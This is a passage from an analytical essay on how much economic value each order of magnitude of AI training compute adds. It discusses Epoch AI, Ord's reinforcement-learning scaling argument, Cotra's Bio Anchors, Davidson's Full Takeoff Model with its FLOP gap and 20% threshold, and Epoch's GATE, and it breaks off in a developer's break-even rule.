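A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the compute more than doubles the output. The extra chips can both run more copies and train a better model that gets more done per unit of inference compute (the compute used to run a model).

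Epoch AI's derivation makes two assumptions. The first is that, for a given model, output is proportional to inference compute *I*. The second is that developers can trade training compute *T* against inference compute, so that a model trained with ten times less compute produces the same output if it gets 10^*c* times more inference compute. Together they imply:

output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is about 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, if a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP each for training and inference and then doubles both, total compute doubles while output quadruples. Techniques for trading between training and inference compute include having a model reason at length before answering, and training a small model on a larger one's outputs.

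If *c* is 1, a tenfold increase in training compute alone multiplies output by ten, and a tenfold increase in both multiplies it by 100. These multipliers are very high, but they are constant because *c* is the same at every scale. Increasing returns to total compute are therefore a reason to think that *m* is large, but not that it is rising.

Epoch AI says that the trade usually works over only a few OOMs, but shows that the argument still holds if developers scale training and inference together. The trade eventually breaks down because each task needs a minimum amount of compute, and beyond a certain amount of training the model stops getting noticeably better at it.

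Epoch AI sets aside how output affects prices, an effect that matters a great deal here. Suppose a task costs $100 if a person does it, and each OOM of training makes the AI ten times cheaper to run. If the AI initially costs $900 to run, using it saves nothing. After one OOM it costs $90 and saves $10, after two it costs $9 and saves $91, and after three it costs 90 cents and saves $99.10. Value-add on this task therefore grows about ninefold with the second OOM and 9% with the third. More efficient models add a lot of value on tasks where AI costs about as much as a person, and little where it is already cheap, unless lower costs lead people to buy much more of the work.

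### Is extra intelligence worth more at the top?

In *Three Observations*, Altman makes the most direct claim that *m* rises, saying that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". The evidence he gives is for a different observation, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. He cites the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. For the super-exponential claim he offers only a thought experiment, asking readers to imagine an AI software engineer with a few years' experience that can do tasks of up to a couple of days, and then 1,000 or a million of them in every field of knowledge work. A million such engineers would be worth a great deal, but the gain would come from their number, so the example doesn't show how much more a smarter one would be worth.

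In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers what happens once AI matches top human researchers. He guesses that another order of magnitude of effective compute would then give three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and performing about 1.2 standard deviations better, measured on the spread of ability among people in the same profession. He calls the post speculative.

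The SD figure comes mostly from exams. GPT-4 probably had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5, and it scored 0.5 SDs higher on the SAT, 1.2 higher on the law school admission test and 1.9 higher on AP calculus. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about 1 SD on competitive programming and on a mathematics competition, with roughly ten times as much effective reinforcement learning compute at each step. Comparisons with human brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest 2 to 6 SDs per OOM, but he gives them less weight.

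In a normal distribution, each additional SD improves a worker's rank by a larger factor than the last, as the table shows for a profession of two million people. The final column is our illustration and assumes that a worker whose rank is ten times better is worth twice as much.

| SDs above the median | Rank among 2 million | Improvement in rank since previous row | Growth in value since previous row |
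|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | | |
| 1 | 317,000 | 3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 2 | 46,000 | 7-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 3 | 2,700 | 17-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 4 | 63 | 43-fold | 3.1-fold |

Value-add per order of magnitude might rise if equal steps in ability multiply value by a growing factor, as Altman claims. Greenblatt thinks AI research has heavy-tailed returns, with the best researchers at an AI company achieving far more than the median one, so he doesn't expect returns to diminish immediately at the top of the human range.

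In his alternative model, however, *m* does not rise. Each OOM improves an AI's rank by a constant factor of 20, so with the same assumption about value, *m* is about 2.5 at every level. He thinks this model may be more accurate around the level of top humans, because AI has historically taken longer to get through that range than a steady gain in SDs would predict. Beyond that range, he thinks the model's progress is too slow. So *m* rises through the top of the human range only if progress there is faster than he expects. He also considers it plausible that returns diminish sharply a little beyond the best humans.

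Many jobs don't reward exceptional ability. A one-in-a-million data-entry clerk isn't worth much more than a competent one. In a LessWrong discussion of *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a commenter suggests that returns to intelligence within the human range vary by task from less than linear to exponential, and that some tasks are basically impossible below a certain level. Altman's claim would then be true of only some work. People's pay is also a poor guide to the value of top ability in AI. The best lawyers earn more partly because there are so few of them, but a model as good as the best lawyer would be available to everyone at once.

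### Which work AI can do first

The simplest argument for a falling multiplier is that AI does the easiest work first, so the value added by each later OOM has to come from harder tasks. Davidson lists many reasons why some tasks need less training compute than others. For example, a task may resemble the text a model trains on, have plenty of examples to learn from, or tolerate mistakes, as in drafting an email but not driving.

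However, the easiest tasks aren't necessarily the most common. If the number of tasks at each level of difficulty follows a bell curve, AI would unlock few tasks at first, then many, then few again. Davidson cites an extrapolation of how GPT models' scores on standard tests grow with compute, in which the models solve the first test about four to five OOMs before the last. He expects economically useful work to be more spread out than this, because researchers chose the tests to be suitably hard for current models. A wide spread means that each OOM unlocks a smaller share of the work, but that share could still be growing or shrinking.

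The hardest tasks could take a very long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy where machines learn from data that production generates. Even when the economy ends up fully automated, the share of tasks that people do shrinks only as a power law in time. For example, if the share were 10% after ten years, it might take ten more years to halve and another 20 to halve again. This slowdown comes late, so it affects the full-automation requirement much more than the 20% threshold.

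A more immediate concern is that AI improves fastest at work a computer can check, as METR's latest results suggest. If developers could only train AI well on checkable work, the amount of that work would set a ceiling. Suppose it made up 15% of all cognitive work by value. The multiplier could be high until AI had learned most of it, but it would then drop towards 1 and AI would never reach the 20% threshold. If checkable work made up 40%, the ceiling wouldn't stop AI from reaching that threshold. Nobody has a good estimate of this share, and developers are trying to raise it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that much of the effort since OpenAI's o1 and o3 models has gone into applying reinforcement learning outside mathematics and coding.

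### Does reinforcement learning give smaller returns?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. It has become a much larger part of training since 2024. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that each order of magnitude of RL compute improves a model much less than an order of magnitude of pretraining or inference compute.

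His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. Later models fit the same pattern. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens.

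Each jump between GPT generations, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies found that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, so Ord infers that it would take about a million times more RL compute. One reason is that a model can learn much less from RL. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that it can learn 1,000 to a million times less information per hour of RL than per hour of pretraining.

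Even so, scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first, because developers started with so little RL. In Ord's example, ten times more RL raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute, an increase of only 0.04 OOMs. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI suggested was the case for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in RL raises total compute 5.5-fold, or 0.74 OOMs. The same improvement in the model then takes 20 times as many OOMs of training compute. A shift to RL can therefore make the measured multiplier very high for a few years and then much lower. Another million-fold increase would need five new data centres for every chip in xAI's data centre, and five years of the world's electricity.

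Epoch AI accepts that RL gains come largely with longer and more expensive answers, but thinks Ord's numbers are too uncertain to support strong conclusions. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, and the slopes are based on a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slopes. In one comparison, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of an older one, although at much smaller scales than o1's. In o1's time, RL was also such a small part of the cost that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient.

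Epoch AI also notes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result, at about a third of the cost. Work that is too expensive to do with a new model may become profitable a year or two later, so some of the value of an OOM may be delayed rather than lost.

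Later experiments suggest that the returns to RL are steady rather than rising. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that scores rise by about the same number of points with each OOM of RL compute, and that they level off only in a late stage that most training runs don't reach. A line fitted to this trend predicted average scores well up to twice the compute used to fit it, but was less reliable for coding and planning. If value is proportional to the score, equal gains in points mean that each OOM multiplies value by less than the one before. Ord's rise from 20% to 80% over four OOMs, at 15 points per OOM, would give multipliers of 1.75, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2.

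Developers can also scale pretraining and RL together. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models with different amounts of both and found that those that predicted text better after pretraining consistently did better after RL. The benefit of more pretraining may therefore show up only when developers add RL, and a comparison that scales only one would miss it. AI revenue and METR's time horizons also kept growing quickly in 2026, after Ord predicted that cheap RL scaling would end after another jump or two. His prediction allowed for those jumps, so this doesn't refute it, but there was no sign of a slowdown by late 2026.

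### Falling prices for what AI does

Whatever AI automates tends to become cheap, because developers compete and copies are easy to make. Spending then shifts to work that AI can't do. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that services such as live music become relatively more expensive as manufacturing gets more productive.

We can estimate the size of this effect using Davidson's value of ρ. Suppose people spend equal amounts on two halves of the economy, and AI then makes one half's output 100 times cheaper relative to the other's. That half's share of spending falls from 50% to about 18%, even though people buy far more of its output. Similarly, in Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating part of a job makes the remaining tasks more valuable, so workers' income can rise.

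Davidson argues that falling prices change who gets paid, not how much AI adds to GDP. The 20% threshold uses 2020 weights for each task, so falling prices don't change it. But they lower revenue-based estimates of *m*, so a forecaster who saw revenue growth slow could wrongly conclude that the threshold was further away.

Slow growth in GDP might mislead forecasters in the same way. According to pushandutt's *How to AI?*, in simulations by the economists Jones and Tonetti, GDP per person stays only modestly above its old trend for a long time, even when AI makes most tasks extremely productive. The few tasks that still need people hold back total output, and the large gain from automating them comes late.

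### Putting the arguments on one curve

AI's value could follow an S-curve as compute grows, with little value at first, then a steep rise, then a plateau. The post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* models the chance that AI succeeds at a given task as a logistic curve, which has this shape. On this curve, each OOM multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor.

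We can apply the same curve to *x*, the share of all tasks that AI can do. The odds, *x*/(1 − *x*), equal the minimum value-add from Davidson's formula as a share of original output. So if *x* follows a logistic curve, the growing value of each further task exactly offsets the slowdown as AI runs out of tasks, and *m* is constant. The table starts at 1% of tasks and triples the odds with each OOM.

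| OOMs of compute | Share of tasks AI can do | Value-add, minimum | *m* | Value-add, maximum | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | | 3% | |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3 | 9% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 8% | 9% | 3 | 30% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 21% | 27% | 3 | 106% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 45% | 82% | 3 | 501% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 71% | 245% | 3 | 4,023% | 8.0 |

AI reaches the 20% threshold after 2.9 OOMs. With Davidson's maximum, *m* rises mostly after that point, where shortages of equipment would limit the increase. The argument that *m* will rise as people move to the remaining work therefore applies to the path from the 20% threshold to transformative AI. Slow automation of the last few tasks would lower *m* on the same path.

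The barriers within jobs apply earlier. If organisations can't use AI in a job until it does most of the steps reliably, AI's value at 1% or 3% of tasks is lower than the table shows and catches up as those barriers fall. That would raise *m* before the 20% threshold, as Davidson's footnote requires. The running cost of AI has a similar effect on tasks where that cost is still close to a person's wage. The limits of RL and of checkable work could begin at any point on the curve. If they began early, *m* would fall before AI reached the threshold.

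OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is only about 0.3% of what the world's workers earn, so realised value-add is at the very start of such a curve. Potential value-add is further along, but by an unknown amount. Coding agents may have crossed one of these barriers in late 2025, as You and Bye suspect. If other occupations have similar barriers and AI crosses them at about the same compute, *m* will rise for the economy as a whole. If AI crosses them one at a time over several OOMs, *m* could stay roughly constant while individual industries change abruptly.

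## What do the main forecasting models assume, and what thresholds do they give?

Forecasting models of AI and the economy need a rule for how much work AI can do at each level of training compute. Any such rule implies a value multiplier *m*. Going from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them multiplies AI's share by five, so if the FLOP gap is *g* orders of magnitude (OOMs), the average multiplier across the gap is:

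m = 5^(1/g)

A gap of one OOM implies a multiplier of 5, a gap of four implies about 1.5, and a gap of eight implies about 1.2. These multipliers apply to the share of tasks at 2020 values, so they leave out the extra output from people moving to the remaining work.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of that year. Nobody had built such an AI, so she used the human brain and evolution as reference points. Her framework is usually called Bio Anchors.

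Part of the estimate depends on what she calls the horizon length, which is how much data a model has to process before developers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A common estimate is that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a model running at that rate has to run for ten seconds per training example, each example takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP. If it has to run for a month, each example takes over five OOMs more. So the compute requirement is much lower if AI can learn to run long projects from short exercises than if it has to practise whole projects.

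The *Takeoff speeds report* gives Cotra's median for transformative AI as about 10³⁵ FLOP. To turn this into a date, she projected that effective compute in the largest training runs would grow by about 0.36 OOMs a year at first and by 0.26 once a single run cost 1% of US GDP.

Bio Anchors gives only this one compute requirement. It doesn't estimate what AI trained with 10³⁰ FLOP could do or what that would be worth, so it has no 20% threshold and no multiplier. This omission matters for the forecast because weaker AI could earn money for larger training runs and help with research long before anyone reached 10³⁵ FLOP.

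### The Full Takeoff Model's task curve

Davidson models the effects of AI before training compute reaches the requirement. His model, set out in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, combines Cotra's framework with economic growth models of automation, such as that of Aghion, Jones and Jones. At each step, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and looks up the share of tasks AI can do at that level. It then calculates how much this automation speeds up research and economic growth, which determines the effective compute in the next run.

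The share of tasks that AI can automate comes from a curve with two inputs, the full-automation requirement and the FLOP gap. Davidson adds one OOM for AGI to Cotra's 10³⁵ FLOP, which gives a requirement of 10³⁶, and his gap of four OOMs then puts the 20% threshold at 10³². He interpolates the requirements for shares between 20% and 100%, as he explains in a shorter post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

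The model's code divides the gap into seven equal parts and places each share a set number of parts below the full-automation requirement. For a four-OOM gap, each part is 0.57 OOMs.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective compute (FLOP with 2020 algorithms) | Percentage points gained per OOM | *m* since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10³⁰ | | |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 9 | |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 9 | 3.4 |
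| 20% | 10³² | 12 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10³³ | 18 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 22 | 1.4 |

Davidson designed the curve so that later OOMs unlock more tasks than earlier ones. He thinks this is very likely, because each recent OOM seemed to have unlocked very few. In his main model, each OOM adds more dollars of value than the last, but the multiplier falls at every step up the table.

Counting the extra output from people moving to other work makes the fall gentler. Under the minimum formula in the previous section, value-add grows 2.6-fold per OOM between 10% and 20% of tasks and 2.2-fold between 20% and 50%. Growth speeds up only after 50%.

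In this model, AI can do nothing below 10³⁰ FLOP, though Davidson didn't believe this literally. The model assumes that the distance from roughly 1% of tasks to 20% is half as long as the FLOP gap. His best guess was that it is at least as long as the gap, but a longer distance would have ruled out some scenarios he wanted to explore. For example, suppose full automation takes 10³⁰ FLOP and the gap is four OOMs. If the distance from 1% to 20% were also four OOMs, AI would have reached 1% of tasks at 10²² FLOP. Training runs had already passed that by 2022, when AI was worth far less than $500 billion a year.

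If we use his best guess instead, the threshold for 1% of tasks is about 10²⁸ FLOP. The multiplier still falls, from 2.1 between the 1% and 20% thresholds to 1.5 afterwards.

### The evidence for a gap of four OOMs

Nobody can observe the FLOP gap directly, so Davidson collected indirect evidence and gave each kind a weight from 1 to 5. The table leaves out three considerations that don't have their own numerical estimates.

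| Evidence | Suggested gap (OOMs) | Multiplier this implies | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between kinds of task | about 5 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | about 5 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability among people | 2 to 3 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability among animals | about 3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Horizon length | more than 5 | below 1.4 | 2 |

**Different tasks.** The benchmark extrapolation in the previous section suggests four to five OOMs. Davidson lowers this to about three because newer training methods get more from each OOM, then adds two because real work is more varied than the benchmarks. He also compares two models of similar size. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft by reinforcement learning, took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, while OpenAI's GPT-1, which learned from text, took 10¹⁹. If some valuable work needs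 training like AlphaStar's, that alone could add four OOMs.

**Progress within one kind of task.** GPT-3 had about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2. Davidson's rough impression was that an AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more jumps of that size, or five OOMs, to do all of them. The gap appears much smaller in Go. About 2,800 rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player, and each doubling of training compute gave DeepMind's Go program 300 to 700 points. Crossing that range therefore takes four to nine doublings, or one to three OOMs. It takes about half as many doublings if we start from players who are nearly good enough to be paid.

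Davidson uses studies of brain volume and intelligence tests to estimate that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. At that rate, a brain ten times larger, which is about 24 steps of 10%, would add around 110 points. He supposes that this is enough to go from doing under 20% of cognitive work to doing nearly all of it. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times more training compute, because it also needs more data, so the gap between those two levels would be two orders of magnitude (OOMs). Human brains are about three times larger than chimpanzees' brains, and this comparison gives a gap of one to two OOMs after allowing for humans' better "software". A comparison with rats gives four to six, but he finds it less convincing.

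**Horizon length.** If AI could do the first fifth of tasks after training on one-second examples but needed year-long examples for the rest, the gap would be 7.5 OOMs. He gives this little weight because he isn't sure horizon length is a useful concept.

The weighted average is 4.2 OOMs if we count the last row of the table as exactly five. The difficulty of automating part of a job, which has a weight of 4, lowers the estimate slightly. Davidson's range of one to eight OOMs is consistent with any multiplier between 1.2 and 5.

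An expert reviewer disputed the method in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer argues that progress within one domain is the wrong kind of evidence because AI has already passed the best people in some domains and barely started in others, so the gap depends on the distance between domains. In the reviewer's view, the evidence from brains is at best a lower bound, since it ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. Averaging several lower bounds gives too low a number, so the highest should be used instead. The reviewer adds that the AlphaStar penalty might come on top of the spread between language tasks, which would make the gap more than eight orders of magnitude.

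The reviewer's argument about lower bounds seems right to me, and Davidson admits that several of his estimates are too low for this reason. But if full automation takes 10³⁶ effective FLOP, a gap of eight OOMs puts the 20% threshold at 10²⁸. By 2026, the largest training runs had long since passed that threshold if algorithms have improved threefold a year, yet AI is not close to doing a fifth of all cognitive work. So a gap this wide is plausible only if full automation takes far more than 10³⁶.

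### Davidson's two estimates compared

Davidson's naive extrapolation and his main model imply different multipliers for the value AI adds per OOM of training compute. The extrapolation assumes that AI could do 1% of cognitive work at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that its value doubles with every OOM. If the doubling continued, AI would do all cognitive work after 6.6 OOMs, at about 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is nearly five OOMs below the 10³⁶ FLOP in his main model.

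We can instead ask what constant multiplier would take AI from 1% at 3 × 10²⁴ to 100% at 10³⁶. Value has to grow 100-fold over 11.5 OOMs:

m = 100^(1/11.5) ≈ 1.49

At this rate AI reaches 20% after 7.5 orders of magnitude, at 9.4 × 10³¹ FLOP. Davidson's own 20% threshold is almost the same, at 10³², though he derived it by subtracting a gap based on benchmarks, games and brains.

The match depends on the compute units and even more on the starting value. The 2022 run is measured in physical FLOP, while 10³⁶ is in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Converting the run to the same units, assuming algorithms improve threefold a year, raises the starting point to 2.7 × 10²⁵ and the threshold only to 2 × 10³². If AI could readily do only 0.1% of cognitive work in 2022, worth $50 billion a year, it would need an average multiplier of 2.0 per order of magnitude to reach 20% at 10³², and 1.5 from there to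 full automation.

So his best guesses imply a multiplier that is constant if AI started at $500 billion and falling if it started lower. His footnote suggests that value-add per OOM may rise. If that means a rising multiplier, the footnote can be right only if at least one of the other numbers changes.

### Why the effect changes direction

Which number changes determines whether a rising multiplier brings the 20% threshold closer or pushes it further away.

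When only today's value is fixed, a rising multiplier lowers the threshold, as in the earlier example, where it fell from 6.3 × 10²⁸ to 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The compute needed for full automation falls too, because it isn't fixed.

If the compute requirement for full automation is also fixed, the multipliers for each OOM must have a fixed product. A multiplier that rises with compute therefore has to start lower, and AI reaches the 20% threshold later. Suppose AI can do 1% of tasks now and will do all of them after exactly two more OOMs. With a constant multiplier of 10, AI does 10% after the first OOM. If the multiplier instead rises from 5 to 20, AI does only 5% after the first OOM and reaches 20% later than with the constant multiplier. If it falls from 20 to 5, AI reaches 20% after the first OOM.

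The table applies this to Davidson's numbers. Every row starts at 1% of tasks at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and ends at 100% at 10³⁶ FLOP.

| Multiplier along the way | 20% threshold (FLOP) | FLOP gap (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Falls smoothly from 1.7 to 1.3 | 1.1 × 10³¹ | 5.0 |
| Constant at 1.49 | 9.4 × 10³¹ | 4.0 |
| Rises smoothly from 1.3 to 1.7 | 5.6 × 10³² | 3.3 |

In his framework, a rising multiplier would raise the 20% threshold about sixfold and shorten the gap. His argument about partly automated jobs works in the same direction.

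Davidson also finds that, for a given full-automation requirement, a narrower gap delays AGI. AI that can do a fifth of tasks speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and with a narrower gap it appears later and has less time to help. So someone who accepts his 10³⁶ requirement and believes that the multiplier rises should expect both the 20% threshold and AGI to come later, with less time between them.

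That conclusion assumes everything else in the model stays the same, which may not be true in practice. A gap might be wide because good training data for the harder tasks is scarce. That scarcity would also slow AI research, so a wide gap could coincide with a later AGI.

It isn't clear which quantity a forecaster should hold fixed. The requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP rests largely on comparisons with brains, and Davidson treats it as very uncertain. When he changes the requirement, he also adjusts the gap to match.

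| Full-automation requirement | His best guess for the gap (OOMs) | Implied 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2 to 3 | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 10³² |
| 10³⁸ | 5 to 6 | 10³² to 10³³ |

Raising the requirement from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ moves the 20% threshold by four to five OOMs, but raising it further to 10³⁸ moves the threshold by at most one. At very high values, the requirement therefore has little effect on when AI will do the first fifth of the work. Sales are stronger evidence about the low end of the curve, and forecasters had far better sales data in 2026 than Davidson had in 2022.

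### Testing the curve against 2026

The reviewer asked for a way to validate the model, and four more years of data allow a rough test. The largest training runs of 2026 used about 10²⁷ FLOP. Multiplying that by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since mid-2020 gives their effective compute, which the model's curve converts into the share of tasks AI should now be able to do.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute in autumn 2026 | Share of tasks on the curve | Value per year |
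|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Davidson's assumption) | 6 × 10²⁷ | 0% | 0 |
| 3-fold | 10³⁰ | 0% | 0 |
| 4-fold | 6 × 10³⁰ | 7% | $3.3 trillion |
| 10-fold | 2 × 10³³ | 42% | $21 trillion |

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about 0.3% of what the world's workers earn. With threefold progress, the largest runs are just reaching the bottom of the curve, so the model is slightly too pessimistic. With fourfold progress, the model implies that AI could readily add 25 times the two companies' revenue, which is high but conceivable. With tenfold progress, it implies that AI could already do 40% of all cognitive work, which is not credible.

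The curve therefore fits current revenue only within a narrow range of rates, where it is so steep that a small error changes the implied value from nothing to trillions of dollars. It is this steep because its lower end was shortened. If the curve instead reaches 1% of tasks at 10²⁸ FLOP, as Davidson preferred, threefold progress implies that AI can now do about 4.5% of tasks, worth $2.2 trillion a year.

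Others have updated the model in the opposite direction, moving the whole curve to fit evidence of what AI can do. One 2025 rerun raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, in line with Epoch AI's measurements. This change alone moved the date of full automation from 2040 to 2034. The rerun also assumed that the AI of late 2024, at roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. With the curve's shape unchanged, this assumption lowers the compute needed for full automation with 2022 algorithms from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The two changes together put full automation in late 2028.

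This rerun holds today's value and the shape of the curve fixed and lets the endpoint vary. Its 20% threshold is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, four OOMs below full automation. Assuming threefold algorithmic progress, the largest runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, so AI should now be able to do about a third of AI research tasks. This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's agents finishing 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, though the 46% isn't weighted by value.

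A one-third share looks much too high for the economy as a whole, because that much cognitive work would be worth over $16 trillion a year. The rerun probably goes wrong by using a share of AI research tasks to place the curve for every occupation. Davidson assumes AI research is easier to automate than other work, so AI might do 40% of it by the time it can do 20% of the rest. The rerun's low threshold is therefore better evidence about AI research than about the $10 trillion milestone.

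### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents a successor to these models, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It also links effective compute to a share of tasks, but it treats compute for training and for running AI as separate inputs. Together these determine which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.

Like Davidson's model, *GATE* uses a single quantity of effective compute to represent all progress in AI, and users can change the requirement for full automation. The 20% threshold therefore depends on the scenario a user chooses. A major difference is that Davidson sets growth rates for investment, while *GATE* calculates the level of investment that would maximise people's consumption over time. In *GATE*, a lower requirement makes investment more worthwhile, so it speeds up the growth of effective compute as well as reducing how much is needed.

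*GATE* also has two extreme assumptions about workers whose tasks AI takes over: they all move smoothly to the remaining tasks, or they all leave the labour force. The choice affects how much output rises at a given automation threshold. With Davidson's value of ρ and unlimited AI labour, automating 20% of tasks raises output by 95% if workers move. If they leave, the remaining 80% of tasks get no extra labour, and output rises by 0.8⁻² − 1, or 56%. If AI only matches what those workers used to produce, output rises by 25% when they move and doesn't rise at all when they leave.

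*GATE* has an optional feature that makes investors uncertain about how much compute it takes to automate each share of tasks. They start with beliefs about this and revise them as they see results. Real forecasters are in a similar position, since they know more about the compute needed to automate small shares of tasks than large ones.

Epoch AI advises users to rely on the model's qualitative results, because its numbers are much less certain. It presents the numbers as forecasts that depend on the chosen settings, not as its own predictions. Some settings also make the calculation unreliable, so Epoch AI suggests changing a setting slightly to see whether a surprising result holds.

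*GATE* uses a fixed number for how well AI can substitute for people, but this may change as AI improves. An AI that does routine work for an experienced lawyer makes the lawyer more productive, while a better one might supervise junior staff and replace the lawyer. Such changes in how firms use AI could raise or lower the value of another OOM, even if the share of tasks AI can automate grows steadily.

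### Objections to a fixed curve

All of these models assume that each share of tasks has a fixed compute requirement. Davidson considers several objections to this assumption in the *Takeoff speeds report*.

Automating a task makes the tasks around it easier to automate. For example, once software handles a company's invoices, they arrive in a standard format and an AI needs less skill to check them. The requirement for automating 30% of tasks should then fall in the years after AI reaches 20%. Davidson agrees, and thinks that leaving this out makes his model overstate the chances of both very fast and very slow takeoffs. He did not adjust the curve because his other uncertainties were larger. The effect would raise the measured multiplier over time, since AI's value would grow even between training runs.

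Another objection is that new tasks keep appearing in the economy, so an AI that can do every cognitive task of 2020 might not be able to do all those of 2035. Davidson answers that new tasks are mostly new uses of existing ones, so the model can represent them by giving more weight to the tasks AI can't do, though he accepts that the objection has some force. If new tasks were counted separately, the requirement for full automation would depend on the date, which would defeat the purpose of a curve that depends on compute alone. New tasks matter less for the 20% threshold, because it uses 2020 weights.

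Raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks also has the odd effect of lowering it for the easiest ones, because the model stretches the lower part of the curve in proportion to the upper part. If a forecaster raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but keeps 20% of tasks at 10³², the gap grows from four OOMs to seven, and the requirement for 5% of tasks falls from 3.7 × 10³⁰ to 3.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In the online version of the model, this change brings forward the date at which AI can do 6% of tasks by about two and a half years. Linking the two ends makes some sense, since tasks that are spread out above 20% are probably spread out below it too, but the link is an assumption, and it affects the part of the curve that forecasters can now observe.

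The most basic objection is to effective compute itself. The reviewer notes that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, as later experiments also found. In the data the reviewer used, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's raised to the power 1.18, so the advantage grows about 150-fold between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP. Three more advances of this kind would make it several million times larger, and the curve would overstate the compute developers need. The reviewer also thought that a new technique like chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, might bring AGI within a few years without much more compute.

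Other critics expect AI to need more than compute. If training on the available data can't teach AI some of the skills that work requires, no amount of compute would be enough to automate the tasks that need those skills. Davidson lists his model's omission of data as a limitation that could make takeoff faster or slower, depending on how quickly developers can obtain data.

### The thresholds side by side

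The table puts the models' thresholds together with Davidson's extrapolation, which isn't a full model but gives the same kind of number.

| Model | 20% threshold (FLOP) | Full automation (FLOP) | Algorithms assumed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's Bio Anchors | none | 10³⁵, for transformative AI | 2020 | none |
| Davidson's extrapolation | 6 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10³¹ if it continued | those in use at the time | constant at 2 |
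| Full Takeoff Model, best guess | 10³² | 10³⁶ | 2020 | falls from 3.4 to 1.4 |
| The same model, 2025 rerun | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³² | 2022 | falls from 3.4 to 1.4 |
| *GATE* | depends on settings | set by the user | measured as effective compute | depends on settings |

The rows use different baseline algorithms, so their numbers can't be compared directly. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they would be about 6,600 times as efficient in mid-2028 as in mid-2020, and a developer could reach the Full Takeoff Model's threshold of 10³² FLOP with a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 2028, which would be just large enough.

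## When is a further order of magnitude worth paying for?

In Davidson's model, spending on training runs grows at a set rate whether or not each run makes money. A compute threshold is only the amount of compute a developer would have to buy, and whether a developer buys it depends partly on the value multiplier *m*, which also determines where the threshold is.

### The developer's break-even rule

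Suppose a developer can train its next model with the same compute as its last one, or with ten times as much. At a fixed price per FLOP, the larger run costs more by nine times the price of the last run. In return, the larger model earns more by (*m* − 1) times what the last model earned. Let *R* be the value that the developer captures from a model over its lifetime, divided by the cost of training it. The larger run pays if:

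(m − 1) × R > 9

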